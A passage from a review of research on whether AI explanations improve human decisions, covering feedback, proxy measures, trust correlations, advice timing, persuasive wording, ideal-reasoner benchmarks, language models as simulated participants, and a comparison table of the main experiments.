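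This finding is promising but is weak evidence about cause, because it rests on 24 results with both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Bansal and colleagues' participants learned the right answers and outperformed the AI, but those who saw no explanations did equally well. The AI was also about as accurate as the participants, which leaves more room for people to contribute. The effect did keep the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time.

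Where feedback helps, an experiment that provides it may overstate how useful an explanation will be to people who don't get feedback. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a loan officer never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Predicting the AI, rating it and relying on it

Some studies of explanations ask people to do a proxy task, such as predicting the AI's output, or to rate the explanations, instead of making the decision the tool is supposed to support. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both methods in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*, using questions about the fat content of meals. Neither reliably predicted how well people made decisions with the AI's help.

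In the apartment experiments, for example, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices, but they corrected its worst mistake less than people who saw no formula. A designer who tested only how well people predicted the prices would have chosen the more harmful display.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Thirty of the studies assessed trust through interviews, observation or other qualitative methods, whose results are hard to turn into a correlation. The pooled result also doesn't show whether the added trust was deserved.

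*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations. Explanations that mark influential inputs, such as heat maps, were more often associated with better opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar examples or named medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions.

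*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) measured stated trust and behaviour in the same people. The 298 participants judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of the students. Trust reported on a questionnaire had a correlation of 0.25 with agreement with the AI. Among participants who answered before seeing the advice, trust also had a correlation of 0.25 with how often they switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

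People can agree with an AI without relying on it, so a low correlation between the questionnaire and behaviour doesn't mean that the questionnaire is wrong and the behaviour right. They measure different things, and people's decisions are the more useful measure of whether an explanation prevents mistakes.

### Why deciding first can help or hurt

The same experiment also varied whether people saw the advice from the start or only after making their own decision. Contrary to most of the earlier evidence, people who decided first were more likely to accept wrong advice. Their odds of doing so were about 1.6 times as high (p = 0.001), with or without explanations.

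By contrast, the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study followed the AI less after recording their own diagnosis, and answering first reduced overreliance in *To Trust or to Think* and in the timed alien puzzles. The difference may be partly due to how confident people were in their first answers. Specialists have good reason to defend a diagnosis. The participants in the student experiment started out 67% accurate, and those who saw the AI agree with most of their answers may have decided it was worth following when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues suggest instead that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to advice. They did not test either idea, and their result depends on only four wrong recommendations, which were the same for everyone.

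The effect of explanations on stated trust also depended on whether people decided before seeing the advice. On a five-point scale, average trust rose from 3.20 to 3.34 with explanations when people decided first, and fell from 3.25 to 3.09 when they saw the advice immediately. By a rough calculation, neither change is distinguishable from chance, but the difference between them is significant (p < 0.01). Results from testing explanations in one order may therefore not hold in the other.

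### More and less persuasive reasons

The wording of an explanation is another design choice, and Marusich and colleagues compared three kinds of text. The neutral version gave reasons, the second gave them "using a persuasive style", and the third used propaganda and logical fallacies. One extreme text described a manager as wielding her degree "like a sword of triumph".

People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave neutral reasons than when it gave only a prediction (p = 0.03). The milder persuasive version had a weaker effect (p < 0.09), and reliance levelled off with the extreme version, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Designers can't assume that plain wording avoids the problem, since the neutral text had the clearest effect on reliance.

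The team also counted how many people were more accurate than the AI itself:

| Shown with the prediction | People who beat the AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 of 80 (30.0%) |
| Neutral reasons | 25 of 80 (31.2%) |
| Persuasive reasons | 18 of 80 (22.5%) |
| Extremely persuasive reasons | 19 of 80 (23.8%) |

These differences could be due to chance. The study could also have missed a small effect on average accuracy, because 80 people per display are far too few to detect a benefit of the size that Haag found. Participants saw the right answer after every case, so the study also tests explanations combined with feedback, and its results show no sign of the large benefit in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis.

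GPT-4o is an old model, but the wording mattered more here than the model's skill. When the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the three styles differed on automatic measures of tone and persuasiveness much as they had with GPT-4o.

### Could anyone have used the explanation?

When an explanation fails to help, either it contained nothing useful or people did not use what it contained. Researchers can tell which happened by comparing people with Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner, who has the same information and also knows how often each signal accompanies a right answer.

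Take an invented AI that reads 100 X-rays for one disease and is right on 70. Its heat map highlights the lungs on 80 films, of which the AI gets 64 right, and an area outside the body on the other 20, of which it gets 6 right. Someone who knew only the AI's overall accuracy would do best by always following it, and would score 70. Someone who also used the heat map would reject the AI's answer on the 20 odd films and get 14 of them right:

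64 + 14 = 78

The heat map can therefore raise the score of a person who can't read the films by up to 8 points. If people with the heat map score 71, they are missing most of that gain, and training might help. If the AI were right on 70% of films regardless of where the map pointed, training people to read the map wouldn't help. In either case, the map would add nothing for an expert who could use all the information in the film.

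In Jabbour and colleagues' hospital study, clinicians failed to act on a useful warning in the heat maps. Many experiments may have the opposite problem of giving participants too little useful information. Berger and colleagues cite Hullman and colleagues' argument that in some studies, even an ideal decision-maker couldn't identify the right answer from the information provided. It would be unfair to blame human bias for mistakes in those studies.

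The benchmark is harder to calculate for written reasons, since every paragraph is different. Researchers first have to reduce each one to features they can count, such as whether it contradicts itself, and the benchmark will miss anything useful that they leave out.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Replacing human participants with language models would make it cheap to test hundreds of explanations. The results may well be useful, because the AI judges in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when they saw plausible explanations, as Kim and colleagues' human participants did.

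But a model can match people's average response without being a good substitute for them. A model processes the whole explanation every time, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source link, and the fraud analysts may have learned to ignore explanations altogether. It also has no patients waiting and no reputation to protect, and its later answers can't show what a person would remember after a month.

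Running one model a thousand times also estimates that model's behavior very precisely, but this is different from sampling a thousand people. If the same model wrote the explanations, it may fail to detect its own errors when simulating a reader. Simulations are probably most useful for finding contradictions and discarding weak designs before an experiment with people.

### The main experiments side by side

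Differences in comparison groups matter when comparing studies. Haag treated predictions with and without a confidence score as the same baseline, although a good confidence score may already help people judge when to doubt the AI. Of the experiments below, only the one on building styles had both a recommendation-only group and a later test without AI, and time was not one of its main outcomes.

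| Study and task | Users | AI accuracy | Explanation | Recommendation-only group | Time | Later unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues: apartment prices | Online workers | Average error under $180,000 | Model's weights | Yes | Not a main outcome | No |
| Bansal and colleagues: reviews, LSAT | Online workers | 84%, 65% | Highlighted words, written arguments | Yes, with confidence | Not a main outcome | No |
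| Kim and colleagues: factual questions | American adults | 50% | Written reasons, sources | Yes | Measured | No |
| Marusich and colleagues: grades, incomes | Online participants | About 67–76% | Neutral or persuasive reasons | Yes | Measured | No |
| Xu and colleagues: skin disease | Public, doctors | 83%, 79% | Heat map, similar images, written reasons | Yes, with confidence | Not a main outcome | No |
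| Jain and colleagues: fact-checking | Online raters | 60.5% on uncertain sentences | Evidence, reasoning | Yes | Measured | No |
| Swaroop and colleagues: alien puzzles | Non-experts | 70% average score | Missing symptom | No | Measured | No |
| Spillner and colleagues: student dropout | Online participants | 73% | Three main factors | Yes | Measured | No |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues: card fraud | Three analysts | Risk score, no verdict | Factor lists | Yes | Measured | No |
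| Lane and colleagues: health proposals | Staff, students, graduates | No certain answers | Written reasons | Yes | Measured | No |
| Gajos and Mamykina: nutrition | Volunteers, online workers | 100% | One-line fact | No | Not a main outcome | Yes, same session |
| Spitzer and colleagues: building styles | Non-experts | 100% | Right or wrong written reasons | Yes | Not a main outcome | Yes, same session |
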